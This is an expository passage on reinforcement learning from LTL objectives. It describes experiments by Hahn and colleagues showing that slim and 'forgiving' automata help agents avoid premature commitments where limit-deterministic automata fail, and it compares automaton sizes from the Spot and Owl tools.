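The equality of PSyn and PSem guarantees that a policy with the right guesses exists, but not that a learner will find it quickly. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random. If it jumps with probability 1/2 at each step and the right moment comes after 20 steps, it will wait long enough in only about one run in a million. In the other runs, it may do everything right in the environment and still receive no reward.

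Hahn and colleagues tested this with environments in which a premature guess is tempting. In one, a counter falls from 12 to 0 and stays there, whatever the agent does. At least one of five labels must eventually hold forever. (The printed formula joins the five conditions with "and", which no run could satisfy.) Four of the labels are true when the counter is above 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the fifth is true when it equals 0. Only the fifth eventually holds forever, but up to four others are true before the counter reaches 0. An agent that chose at random between waiting and committing to any label currently true would reach 0 without a wrong commitment in fewer than one run in a million.

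The agent failed to learn the right choice with a limit-deterministic automaton of 7 states, but succeeded with a "slim" automaton of 275 states and the same training parameters. Slim automata, which Hahn and colleagues introduced, never offer more than two transitions for the same label. They are good for MDPs but usually not limit-deterministic.

In a second environment, the agent takes chocolates from five boxes of 12, and the total remaining must eventually become odd and stay odd. Each chocolate taken switches the total between odd and even, so the agent must empty a box, make the total odd, and then keep reaching into the empty box. Even on the quickest route to an empty box, the total is odd six times, and a three-state automaton allows a premature jump each time. A slim automaton with four states allows the jump only after two odd totals in a row, which cannot happen until a box is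 empty. The agent reliably learned an optimal policy with the slim automaton but not with the three-state one.

A third environment tests whether the agent can correct a mistake. The requirement is (F G *x*) ∨ (G F *y*), so either *x* must eventually hold forever or *y* must hold infinitely often. If a run shows *x* at first, for about 50 steps on average, it can later satisfy only the condition on *y*; if it shows *y* first, it can satisfy only the condition on *x*. With a typical limit-deterministic automaton, the agent cannot undo a commitment to the wrong condition. Hahn and colleagues also built a "forgiving" automaton by hand, which lets the agent change its guess any number of times. The agent learned best with the forgiving automaton, worst with the limit-deterministic one, and in between with the slim automaton, which allows a correction in only one direction.

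They then compared three such automata on a harder task, in which the agent must satisfy the same requirement while balancing a pole on a moving cart. They concluded from the learning curves, each an average of three runs, that the choice of automaton matters here too. Three runs are few, and the definition of good-for-MDPs automata covers only finite processes, while the cart's position and the pole's angle vary continuously.

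An automaton that is easier to learn with can be hard to obtain. Hahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random LTL formulas and translated them into automata with Spot, a general-purpose tool. Of these automata, 315 were deterministic. For each of the other 685, they tried to prove that it was good for MDPs by showing that it could imitate a suitable limit-deterministic automaton step by step. This worked for 115, failed for 501 and ran out of time for 69. The test can miss automata that are good for MDPs, so a failure does not show that an automaton is unsuitable.

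Spot's 115 automata had about 15 states on average, compared with 46 for those from Owl, a tool that produces limit-deterministic automata. But Spot's automaton was smaller in only about 24% of these cases, so a few very large automata from Owl account for most of the difference. Size is also a poor guide to how easily an agent learns, since the agent in the counter experiment succeeded with a 275-state automaton and failed with a 7-state one.
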